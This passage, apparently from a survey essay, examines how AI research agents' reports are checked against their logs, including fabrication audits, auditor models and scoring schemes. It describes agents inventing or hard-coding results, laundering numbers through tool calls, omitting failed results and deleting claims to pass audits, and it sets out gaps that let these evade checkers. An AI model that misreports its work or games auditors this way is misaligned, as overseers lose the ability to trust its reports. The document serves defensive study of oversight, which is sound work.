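Some of the fakes "launder" an invented number by passing it through a calculator. For example, an agent could add zero to 7.9 and get 7.9 back with a genuine record of the call. A check that accepts any tool output as a source would approve the number. To catch the fake, a checker has to trace the calculator's inputs and find that no recorded simulation or measurement produced the 7.9.

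### Results the agent leaves out

Meng and Pfister divide the requirement for evidence into two parts. Every claim must have a recorded chain of evidence, and the chain must support the claim. A report that never mentions the failed toxicity prediction can satisfy both, because each claim it does make has a source.

Strict checks may encourage omissions, because deleting a failed claim clears the error just as correcting it does. ScientistOne removes claims it can't support, and its verifier for numbers would not detect if this also removed a useful result.

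NabaOS partly solves this problem by writing a receipt for every call, so its software can list the calls that the response never mentions. In the two-compound report, that list would include the toxicity call if the agent had left it out. But a scientific agent may make hundreds of calls while fixing bugs or trying out settings, and most of them don't belong in a report. Basu's test contains no omitted results, so it can't measure how useful the list would be.

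A more direct solution is to require particular claims in advance. In DREAMS, a supervisor specifies which results the report must contain before the agent writes it, so the agent can't omit an inconvenient one unnoticed. A chemist could require the IC50, log S and toxicity of both compounds. The agent would then have to fill six slots, and its record would only support writing that the prediction failed in the two toxicity slots.

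*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to an agent that writes research papers. The agent can't start writing until every claim it has kept rests on a chain of evidence the system accepts, and until the results cover everything the task requires. Without the second condition, the agent could meet the first by keeping one easy claim and discarding the rest.

EviGraph's results show that an agent's approval of its own evidence is weak evidence by itself that its claims are supported. The claim support rate in the finished papers was only 37.85%, though this was higher than the 27% of the strongest competing system, which used the same language model.

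A list of required claims covers only the results that somebody expected to need. If the binding predictor had returned a warning that compound B was outside the range of molecules it was trained on, none of the six slots would have required the agent to report the warning. A general slot for warnings and failed calls would cover that case, provided the tool returned the warning in a form that the software records.

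## What if the recorded output is itself misleading or incomplete?

Naming the right tool call doesn't help if that call's output misdescribes what happened. Suppose the binding predictor crashes on compound B, and the agent instead runs a short script that prints "B IC50: 40 nM". The software records this output, so the report's 40 nM matches the record exactly, even though no predictor returned that number.

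The table below gives four ways a report on the two compounds could agree with the files and still mislead.

| What happened | What the files show | Claim that passes | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script printed a value typed into its own code | An output line giving 40 nM for B | B's predicted IC50 is 40 nM | The script |
| The agent typed a value into a results file | An entry of 40 for B | B's predicted IC50 is 40 nM | A log of which program wrote the file |
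| A toxicity search stopped after the first 1,000 records | "No toxicity records found for B" | The database has no toxicity records for B | The search tool's code, or a clearer message |
| The agent remembered a value and never ran the predictor | A published table with the same value, −3.2 | The predictor gave A a log S of −3.2 | The list of tool calls |

### FabScore: reading and running the code

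Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSCORE*, describe a system that checks AI-written papers against the code behind them. A coding agent, which is a language model that can read files and run commands, works through four stages:

1. It extracts the numerical results from the paper's tables and results section, along with the figures, and treats each as a claim.
2. It reads the paper, the code and any stored outputs without running anything, and settles the claims it can.
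3. It runs the relevant experiments for the claims that remain.
4. It gives every claim one of six verdicts.

Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers containing 6,978 claims.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, stored results or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files | The agent can't find any relevant code | 28.8%, together with the next row |
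| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant material exists, but not enough to decide | See above |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code runs a different experiment from the one in the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The paper's numbers differ from those the code produced | 3.0% |

The three kinds of fabrication add up to 1,479 claims, or 21.2%. "Fabrication" is a strong word for some of these, because it covers any mismatch between the paper and the code, including ordinary bugs and wrongly coded formulas, though not missing code alone.

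The 21.2% is also an average over very different sources. Three are automated research systems, and the others are accepted and rejected papers from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Couldn't be settled | Fabricated | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
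| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The 27 rejected papers contain about half of all the fabrications. The accepted papers look much better mostly because FabScore couldn't settle two-thirds of their claims. Among the claims it did settle, 37% were fabricated.

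FARS is the newest of the three systems and did far better than the others. The AI Scientist and MLR-Agent papers come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so we probably can't infer much about current agents from their rates. *Into the Unknown* tested newer agents, and its judge also found very few hard-coded results.

### How reliable FabScore is

Six AI researchers reviewed the fabrications that FabScore reported in 30 of the papers, once with Anthropic's Claude Code as the coding agent and once with OpenAI's Codex.

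| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications reported | 144 | 337 |
| Confirmed by the reviewers | 142 | 270 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |

Codex was too quick to treat a gap in the evidence as fabrication. It wrongly labelled 67 claims as fabricated, and for 54 of these the reviewers thought the evidence was insufficient either way.

Chen and colleagues didn't measure recall, because finding every fabrication in a paper by hand would have taken too long. The reviewers checked only claims that FabScore had already flagged. Claude Code seems to have missed many fabrications. It found 142 confirmed ones, while Codex found 270 in the same papers, so if both agents worked from the same list of claims, Claude Code's recall was at most 142/270, or 53%. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full set of 144 papers because of its precision, so the true fabrication rate in those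 papers could be well above 21.2%.

### What log matching alone could catch

Chen and colleagues also had a language model sort the fabrications by cause. The counts below are its percentages multiplied by the number of fabrications of each kind.

| Cause | Fabrications | Share of all 1,479 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded or simulated values replace part of the experiment | 524 | 35% |
| The code gets a formula or metric wrong | 282 | 19% |
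| The code's steps differ from those in the paper | 221 | 15% |
| The reported value conflicts with stored logs or result files | 177 | 12% |
| Made-up data replaces real data | 64 | 4% |
| Other causes | 211 | 14% |

A checker that just compares reports with logs can detect only conflicts with stored results. These account for 177 of the 206 result fabrications (85.9%) but only 12% of all fabrications. In one case, a FARS paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points when the difference in its results file was 2.2.

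Most of the other faults leave a log that agrees with the paper. One Agents4Science paper reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, which it defined as the share of trials in which the system reached its goal. The evaluation script added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85 instead of running such trials. If the script logged its results, a checker would find that the mean and spread in the log matched those in the paper.

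The 12% is only a rough estimate. FabScore gives each claim one label, and data faults take priority over experiment faults, which take priority over result faults. A claim with both faulty code and a conflicting log therefore counts as an experiment fabrication, even though log matching could have caught it, which would make 12% too low. The figure could also be too high, because it assumes a checker that catches every conflict. The wrong values in agents' papers usually match something else in the files, so a checker could miss them.

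Running the code again isn't enough either. A script with a hard-coded result of 40 nM will print 40 nM every time, so someone or something has to read the code. Simple rules can find some of the cruder cases, such as the typed-in results and made-up data that Yang and colleagues' VeriLoop looks for. A wrong formula is harder to find because it looks like any other calculation.

Reviewers who read only the paper are unlikely to notice these faults. On the Agents4Science papers, the conference's AI reviewers raised concerns about 13.8% of the fabrications that FabScore found, and 10.2% of the experiment fabrications. When they noticed a problem, it was usually because the paper contradicted itself.

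### When the tool's message hides a limit

A tool's output can mislead an agent even when the agent does nothing wrong. A research assistant used by the Piłsudski Institute in New York searches an archive of 17,807 historical documents. The archive has 4,772 matches for 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". An agent could easily conclude that the archive held only 20 documents from 1920, and a checker that compared this answer with the output would approve it.

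*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examines four such faults in this system. Besides the missing total, one tool reported a full-text search when it had stopped after a million characters. An early draft of the same tool presented estimated page numbers as exact. Other tools printed document numbers with no indication that page scans were numbered separately.

Jeffries wrote a clearer message for each of 40 tool results, ten per fault, and gave agents built on three models both the original and the clearer messages. In a separate test, three verifiers judged a false answer to each case. Each case's answer was the same with both messages, so any difference in the verdicts came from the wording of the message.

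| What the original message left out | Agents' unsupported answers, original wording | Agents' unsupported answers, clear wording | False answers accepted, original wording | False answers accepted, clear wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit on the text searched | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The total number of matches | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
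| Which numbering system a number came from | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

For the first three faults, the verifiers reversed all 90 of their verdicts. They hadn't really been careless before, since they had to decide whether the output supported the answer, and as far as they could tell, it did.

In a follow-up test, Jeffries gave each of 46 false agent-written answers to two verifiers. The verifiers accepted 96% when asked whether the output supported the answer and 98% when asked whether the answer was correct. Once they also had the facts they had been missing, they still accepted 61% as supported but none as correct. A verifier therefore needs both the missing facts and instructions that let it use them to contradict the tool's output.

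Labels did little to stop agents from confusing the two kinds of number. When the agents had to supply a scan number but the output contained only a document number, most gave the document number. Nearly every document number was also a valid scan number for some unrelated item, so the system would return the wrong page without an error. Jeffries concludes that software should reject the wrong kind of number instead of relying on a label. A lab that numbers both its compounds and its samples from 1 could have the same problem.

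These rates come from a stress test of one system, with faults that Jeffries already knew about. The agents saw a single output and couldn't make another call to investigate. The clearer messages also gave instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the test doesn't show how much the added facts helped on their own.

Hidden defaults could mislead a scientific agent in the same way. If the solubility predictor assumes pH 7 and prints only "log S: −3.2", neither the agent nor the checker can tell that the value may not apply in the stomach. The developer can prevent this by having the tool print the pH as well.

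Such messages may not be hard to find. Jeffries asked two coding agents to compare each tool's message with what its code did, and they found similar faults in two popular open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. In Hermes, a file search cut long lines at 500 characters with no notice, which could remove the last columns from a row of results.

### Answers without a tool call

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) tested agents that extract values from datasheets for electronic components. The usual test checks whether the extracted value matches the datasheet. During development, an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen passed on every claim without opening any datasheets, and it invented the source text it quoted.

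The cause was a setting meant to put the final answer in a fixed format. On the server that ran Qwen, it applied from the first word of every reply and blocked the symbol that starts a tool call, so the model could only fill in the answer format. The values may have come from its training data, or the prompt may have helped, since a later code review found that the prompt leaked the graded answers.

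Ye and Lin now log every tool call and apply two rules to answers that pass the usual test. One flags runs in which the agent never opened any part of the datasheet. The other flags runs in which the agent opened it but never used the text search or table tools, which it would need for a second look. The rules caught all 50 planted faults and flagged none of 207 normal runs.

The planted faults consisted of withholding the tools that the rules check for, which makes the perfect detection rate less impressive. The lack of false alarms is more useful, but the 207 runs repeat the same 74 combinations of claim and model, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 4%.

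The rules also can't detect when the agent has read the wrong document. Ye and Lin tested this by making the tools return either nothing or the datasheet for a different component. In 100 such runs, the agents mostly declined to answer, but gave eight wrong answers. Six of these accurately reported what the wrong datasheet said. Searching the correct datasheet for the agent's quotation exposed every run that had stored a quotation.

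Agents can also claim to have run a program when they have not. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, looked for such claims in models' answers to 436 problems in atmospheric science. Two automated annotators screened the suspicious answers, and two experts confirmed ten invented runs. Eight came from ClimateGPT, a pair of models adapted for climate science, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B.

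These ten answers are out of many thousands, and none came from the leading models. But the search looked for particular wording, so it would miss an invented run described in other words.

In most of the study, the model had to write a function, which separate software ran to get the number for grading. The model couldn't supply that number by inventing a run, but it could still misdescribe a real one. One problem on air pollution required Turner's published coefficients. GPT-5.5 said it had used them, but its code used Briggs's. The code ran and its output was genuine, so a checker would have to read the code to notice the mismatch.

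### Gaps in the record itself

Checks for missing tool calls, including checks that use signed receipts, depend on the harness, the software that runs an agent's tools and usually keeps the only record of what happened.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearsay* that this record can look complete when parts are missing. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected them and prompted the model for a single call, but the saved record omitted both the three calls and the rejection. Such gaps affected 19 of 28 runs with one model. None of the 16 agent frameworks examined in the paper keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

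A hash chain links the entries in a log so that later changes show up, but it doesn't detect entries that were false when they were written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness, then made the harness leave out a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified all 28 false records.

One solution is a second log, kept by separate software, that records the messages between the harness and the model, the programs started and the files changed. Comparing it with the harness's own log shows what the harness left out or added. On 84 runs, with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones for added or changed text. It also found that SWE-agent had left calls out of 15 of those unaltered records.

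The second log records what a program printed only if the harness sends that text to the model, so it can miss a change to the last output of a run. It also wouldn't help with the script that prints 40 nM, because both logs would show the same output.

### Which files may count as evidence

These cases support treating a file as evidence for a claim if a recorded run produced it, software outside the agent's control kept the record, and the program calculated the value from its inputs rather than having it hard-coded. The agent's notes and drafts don't count as evidence.

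*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) instructs an auditor not to treat a summary of success as evidence, even if it reports that tests passed. The auditor has to see the command, the input, the working directory and the result.

Most checkers exclude only some of the files that an agent could have written itself. The checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues excludes notes but accepts JSON files, although an agent can type a number into either. A trace can often show whether a program generated the file or the agent wrote it directly.

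*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reconstructs each file's history from the agent's log. The reconstruction may contain mistakes, so if the real file still exists, the judge must treat it as definitive.

FabScore's instructions also sensibly treat a saved table of results as insufficient if the agent can't find the program that produced it, and a picture of a graph as insufficient without the data behind it.

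Many true claims won't satisfy the rule. For example, an agent may copy correct values into a summary file by hand. The checker should look for the original output before flagging such values.

A stricter check that excluded everything the agent had influenced would leave almost nothing to check against, because in computational research the agent usually writes the scripts that produce the results. So the checker has to accept those results and then examine the scripts, which is slower and less certain than comparing numbers.

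Often the necessary files aren't available. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, 83% of the systems release their code but only 38% release the traces and random seeds needed to repeat a run exactly. Some experiments also take too long to repeat. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes another system that reads and runs the code behind agent-written papers. This system has separate verdicts for "mismatched", "blocked" and "not reproduced", so a failed attempt to repeat a result doesn't have to count as a contradiction.

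A lab can make the rule much easier to apply to predictors by running them on a server that the agent can't edit. The server would log each compound, setting and result, including any defaults and warnings. The invented 40 nM would then fail the check, because the log would have no successful prediction for B. A checker would still have to read the agent's own scripts, because the server wouldn't log the analysis done in them.

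## How far can a language-model auditor's verdict be acted on?

Comparing an agent's scripts with its logs can take a person hours, so researchers increasingly give the job to a language-model auditor. A RAGAS-style judge receives a claim and a few passages that other software selected, and if those passages omit the relevant line, the judge can't search for it. An auditor can search the whole trace, open files and run small calculations. In the better designs, it must also cite a location for each verdict.

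If an agent falsely claims that compound A's log S is −4.7, a judge that sees only the output for compound B may well accept the claim. An auditor can search the trace for solubility calls, read the input to each one, and report that call 3 returned −3.2 for A, so anyone who doubts the verdict can check that call.

### An auditor that has to prove its findings

An auditor is also an agent that writes claims about a record, so it can make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by requiring its auditor, Sauron, to prove each finding before using it.

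Sauron grades an agent's work against a list of criteria for the task. In one example, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a savings report. One criterion is that the report's Amazon total matches the account data. A model called the investigator finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account lookup. It proposes each finding as a short claim with a location.

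Separate software then fetches the content at that location. A program compares exact claims, such as stored values, with that content. If a claim needs interpretation, another model call receives only the claim and the cited content, not the investigator's reasoning, and checks whether the content fully supports the claim. Rejected claims go back to the investigator with a reason. Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it, and saves those claims and their locations as a receipt.

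Sauron doesn't treat an empty search result as proof that something never happened, because the search may have used the wrong words. To establish that an agent never called a tool, it has to go through every recorded call. If it runs out of budget before settling a criterion, it marks the criterion as failed but notes that evidence was missing.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs of a personal assistant, using 2,586 criteria that people had also graded. The assistant had failed about 30% of these criteria. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron detected the failed criteria with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.97, and cost about $3 per run. Its F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.65 for a judge that saw only the assistant's final response.

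Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels in only 65 cases, and 62 of those differences were over how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. Sauron usually applied the wording more literally than people did. A scientific auditor could easily apply the phrase "about six times as potent" too literally in the same way.

Access to the trace matters more than how the model searches it. On a smaller set of 860 criteria, removing access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. Putting the whole trace in the prompt, instead of letting the model search it, raised F1 by 0.01 but tripled the cost. Skipping claim verification lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%.

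In another test, the researchers planted faults in recorded runs and paired each altered run with a clean version. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean versions. A simpler judge with the full trace in its prompt caught 84% and flagged 13%.

The auditor did worse on real errors. On 117 traces from the TRAIL benchmark, it found 73% of the places where people had marked an error, but got both the place and the type of error right for only 44%. On 31 traces from coding agents, those figures were 43% and 10%. Part of the drop is because TRAIL is a harder task, with 21 types of error to tell apart. Still, I wouldn't expect the 97% to hold for errors that nobody planted.

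### Supported by the trace, or true?

*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) audits answers to 230 real financial questions from 18 combinations of model and agent software. For each claim, the auditor decides separately whether the trace supports it and whether it is true, which gives four possible outcomes. Tool outputs count as support, as do calculations whose operands appear in the trace, but the agent's own reasoning doesn't. To decide whether a claim is true, the auditor can also search the web.

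| Outcome | Does the trace support it? | Is it true? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any answer | Inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970 |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | Yes | A correct definition of "cost of capital" that the agent never looked up |
| Unverified | No | Can't tell | A range of property yields at high interest rates |
| Hallucinated | No | No | A share price is up 16.6% this year, when it is down about 17% |

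The inflation claim counts as grounded even though it is wrong. The agent copied it from someone's reading notes on an investment book, but the book itself gives about 2.5%.

Financial experts checked samples of the verdicts. The auditor agreed with them on whether a claim was supported for 92.3% of 2,126 claims, and on whether a claim was true for 91.6% of 1,372 claims. The experts agreed with each other roughly as often.

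Judging whether a claim is grounded separately from whether it is true keeps many true claims from being flagged as hallucinations. If Zhou and colleagues had treated every ungrounded claim as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would have been true, depending on the agent. The share is highest for GPT-6 Astra, which often answers correctly from what it learned in training.

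Incomplete records also make a verdict harder to interpret. Only partial traces were available for two commercial agents, and the auditor found support for just 12% and 1% of their claims, though most of the rest were true. We can't tell how many of those claims the agents had looked up, so the low scores may be due more to gaps in the log than to what the agents did.

Checking whether a claim is supported works the same way in science as in finance. Checking whether it is true is harder in science, because many financial facts appear in public filings, while the result of a simulation an agent has just run does not appear on any website. An auditor could check background statements, such as which gene marks endothelial cells, but it would mark most new results as unverified.

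### FaithDetector

Computational research looks more like software development than like finance, since research and development both leave scripts, commands and logs. Yang and colleagues classified the false claims that coding agents make about their own work, then used those categories to build an auditor called FaithDetector. It gives GPT-6 Astra the agent's report, the trace leading up to it, and guidance on common faults, such as overstated success or evidence from the wrong version of a program. For each claim, it returns a verdict with the evidence and a reason.

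The researchers compared it with the same model given the same trace and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Method | Unfaithful claims flagged (of 484) | Faithful claims flagged (of 1,872) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| One-sentence request | 289 | 78 | 78.8% | 59.7% |

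An auditor with access to the trace still needs good instructions. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the false claim, while an auditor given the plain request missed it.

Some of FaithDetector's false alarms come from too strict a standard of proof. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file had been absent before, and the command normally creates it, so the annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked afterwards that the file existed.

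The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, since the same team developed the guidance and the labels, and acknowledges that the two may share errors. Wrong quantities also made up only 3% of the false claims the team had classified earlier. FaithDetector is therefore a promising model for checking claims such as "we ran ten repetitions", but there is little evidence of how well it would check a table of 50 measurements.

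### How many flags are right?

An auditor's precision depends on what share of the claims are wrong. In FaithDetector's test, about a fifth of the claims were wrong. If only 5% were wrong in a paper with 147 numbers, the average for the agent-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran through their checker, the paper would have about 7 wrong numbers and 140 sound ones. A checker that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound numbers would then raise about 7 true flags and 14 false ones, so only a third of its flags would be right.

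In general, if *q* is the share of claims that are wrong, *r* is the share of errors caught and *f* is the share of sound claims wrongly flagged, then

share of flags that are right = *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

The table below shows the same paper with different checkers. The last two rows combine two checkers. Each catches 90% of errors and flags 10% of sound numbers, and their mistakes are assumed to be independent.

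| Checker | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 6.6 | 14.0 | 32% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 10% | 7.3 | 14.0 | 34% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 6.6 | 7.0 | 49% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 6.6 | 2.8 | 70% |
| Two checkers, and both must flag | 6.0 | 1.4 | 81% |
| Two checkers, and either may flag | 7.3 | 26.5 | 22% |

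The share of an auditor's flags that are right rises greatly with fewer false alarms but barely changes when it catches more errors. FaithDetector wrongly flagged only 2.2% of faithful claims. With the same error rates on this paper, about 67% of its flags would be right, compared with 91% in its own test.

A list of flags can be useful even if only a third of them are right. A reviewer would check 21 numbers instead of 147 and still find nearly all the errors. But software that deleted every flagged number would remove 14 correct numbers along with 7 wrong ones.

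### When two checkers share their mistakes

The 81% figure for two checkers holds only if they make different mistakes. If the second checker repeats half of the first one's false alarms, seven false alarms remain instead of 1.4, and only 46% of the flags are correct.

Two auditors are likely to make the same mistakes if they use the same model, see the same excerpt or rely on the same misleading tool message. In Jeffries' test, three verifiers accepted the same false answers because the search tool did not report its limits to any of them. Combining methods that work differently is better, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues did when they paired a rule-based checker with a language model.

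Apparent agreement between judges can also result from a technical fault. In *GSAR*, Kamelhar (2026) ran the same scoring system with judges from several companies. The login to the model server changed, and four of the runs silently switched to a simple rule-based substitute. In a table, the results would have looked like independent models agreeing. Kamelhar found the fault only by inspecting the raw output.

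It makes sense to audit a report with a different model from the one that wrote it. Kamelhar recommends this because a model may have the same blind spots when it checks its own work. Zhou and colleagues tested for favouritism by having a model from another family regrade answers to 100 questions. Their usual judge, from DeepSeek, had favoured agents built on DeepSeek's model by 0.11 points out of 100, which is indistinguishable from zero. The test covered general quality scores, not the audit of individual claims.

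### What should happen after a failed check?

The right response depends on why the claim failed. If the record contains the correct value, the agent can rewrite the claim. The claim about A's log S needs only a rewrite, because call 3 gives −3.2. The agent should take the value from the record, not from the auditor's explanation, which may be wrong.

If the log contains no answer, somebody has to rerun the tool or drop the claim. The toxicity prediction timed out, so rewriting the report cannot establish that the compounds are safe. When a tool's results vary between runs, an agent could keep rerunning it until it gets a value that suits its report, so the log should keep every attempt.

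Human review suits claims that depend on judgment, such as the recommendation of compound B, and claims that the auditor seems to interpret differently from how the report meant them. It is also the sensible default for flags that are often wrong. Yang and colleagues describe FaithDetector as support for a reviewer, who should check the evidence and make the final decision.

Blocking the whole report is the most drastic option, and false alarms add up over a long report. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per claim, a rule that covered only five headline numbers would still pass a sound report about 90% of the time. Blocking therefore makes most sense for the few claims that somebody is about to act on, such as the IC50 a lab will use to choose which compound to make.

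### GSAR on compounds A and B

GSAR, which Kamelhar designed for agents that investigate computer failures, chooses the response automatically. A language-model judge sorts the claims in a report into four groups: grounded (*G*), ungrounded (*U*), contradicted (*X*) and complementary (*K*). A complementary claim offers a valid alternative view that neither repeats nor conflicts with the others. Each claim has a weight for the kind of evidence behind it, and *W* is the total weight of a group. The score is

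*S* = (*W*(*G*) + *W*(*K*)) / (*W*(*G*) + *W*(*U*) + ρ*W*(*X*) + *W*(*K*)),

where ρ is the contradiction penalty, normally 0.5. At 0.80 or above, the system releases the report. From 0.65 up to 0.80, it rewrites the text without running any tools. Below 0.65, it revises the plan and sends agents back to collect more evidence, at most twice. If the report still falls short, it goes out with a warning.

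I score the report on A and B using Kamelhar's default weights, which are 1 for values presented as tool outputs, 0.95 for other specific figures and 0.60 for inferences. I chose each claim's category myself.

| Claim | Group | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| B's IC50 is 40 nM | Grounded | 1.00 |
| B is about six times as potent as A | Grounded | 0.95 |
| B's pIC50 is 7.4 | Grounded | 0.95 |
| A's log S is −4.7 | Contradicted | 1.00 |
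| Both compounds are non-toxic | Ungrounded | 0.60 |
| B is the better candidate | Ungrounded | 0.60 |

The grounded claims add up to 2.90 and the ungrounded ones to 1.20, so

*S* = 2.90 / (2.90 + 1.20 + 0.5 × 1.00) = 2.90 / 4.60 ≈ 0.63.

This score is just below 0.65, so GSAR would collect more evidence. That is the right response to the toxicity claim, but the log S value only needs correcting. The outcome also depends heavily on how the judge labels the recommendation. If the judge called it complementary, with a weight of 0.85, the score would rise to 0.77 and GSAR would only rewrite the text, without repeating the toxicity prediction. Choosing an action for each failed claim would be safer than choosing one for the whole report.

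The contradiction penalty is also odd. With ρ at 0.5, a contradicted claim lowers the score half as much as an unsupported claim of the same weight. If the judge had found no evidence about A's solubility, the score would have been lower, at 0.57. Kamelhar caps ρ at 1, so a claim that the record refutes can never lower the score more than an equally weighted claim that the record doesn't mention, though a scientist would probably want it to.

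The published tests use FEVER, a collection of short factual claims that people checked against Wikipedia. None of them uses scientific traces, or even traces of computer failures. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, GSAR labelled only 24% of the false claims as contradicted, while RAGAS gave low scores to 63% of them and Vectara's HHEM to all of them. The comparison is a little unfair, because GSAR can also label a false claim as ungrounded, and HHEM was trained on FEVER.

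A more worrying result comes from summaries that a model wrote with deliberate mistakes. A different model graded how faithful 50 of these were, and its grades correlated slightly negatively with GSAR's scores (−0.24, 95% interval −0.49 to 0.02). The two agreed on whether to release the summary 48% of the time. On single claims, the correlation was 0.53. Kamelhar advises users to adjust the weights and thresholds using a human-graded sample of their own reports, and a lab should do that before it bases any decision on the score.

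### Passing by saying less

Kamelhar keeps contradicted claims in the denominator so that a writer can't gain by hiding them, but this works only if the claims are still in the report when the judge reads it. The paper proves that deleting a contradicted claim raises the score, and the two-compound report shows how much deletion can raise it.

| Version of the report | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|
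| All six original claims | 0.63 | Collect more evidence |
| Log S claim deleted | 0.71 | Rewrite |
| Log S and toxicity claims deleted | 0.83 | Release |
| Log S corrected, and toxicity claim replaced by "the prediction failed" | 0.89 | Release |

The version with both claims deleted still recommends B, but it no longer mentions solubility, A's one advantage, or toxicity, which nobody has measured. It contains no false numbers, but it is still a bad basis for choosing a compound. The version that honestly corrects the claims scores a little higher, but both versions lead to the same action, and deleting the claims takes less work than correcting them.

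An agent can also pass an audit by hedging its claims. "B may be more potent than A" is harder to fault than "B is about six times as potent", but less useful. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places when one of them, a chart button, didn't have it. A good correction keeps the locations that were updated and says that the button has no tooltip. Withdrawing the whole claim would satisfy a checker that looks only for false statements, but it would hide work the agent had done.

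An auditor's reliability matters most if developers use its verdicts as rewards in training, since an agent could then learn whatever gets past the auditor. Sanayei and colleagues hope to use the auditor Sauron this way, but they haven't tested it against agents trained to exploit it, and they warn that text an agent plants in its files could sway it. For evaluations, Yang and colleagues propose writing an overstated, a faithful and an overly cautious report on the same work. All three should get the same credit for the task, but the faithful one should get the best score for reporting.

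For a single report, a simpler precaution is to keep the list of claims from before each revision. Kamelhar recommends storing the judge's full classification, not just the score. Software could then compare the lists and show a reviewer any flagged claim that disappeared without a correction. In the report on A and B, those would be the claims about solubility and toxicity.
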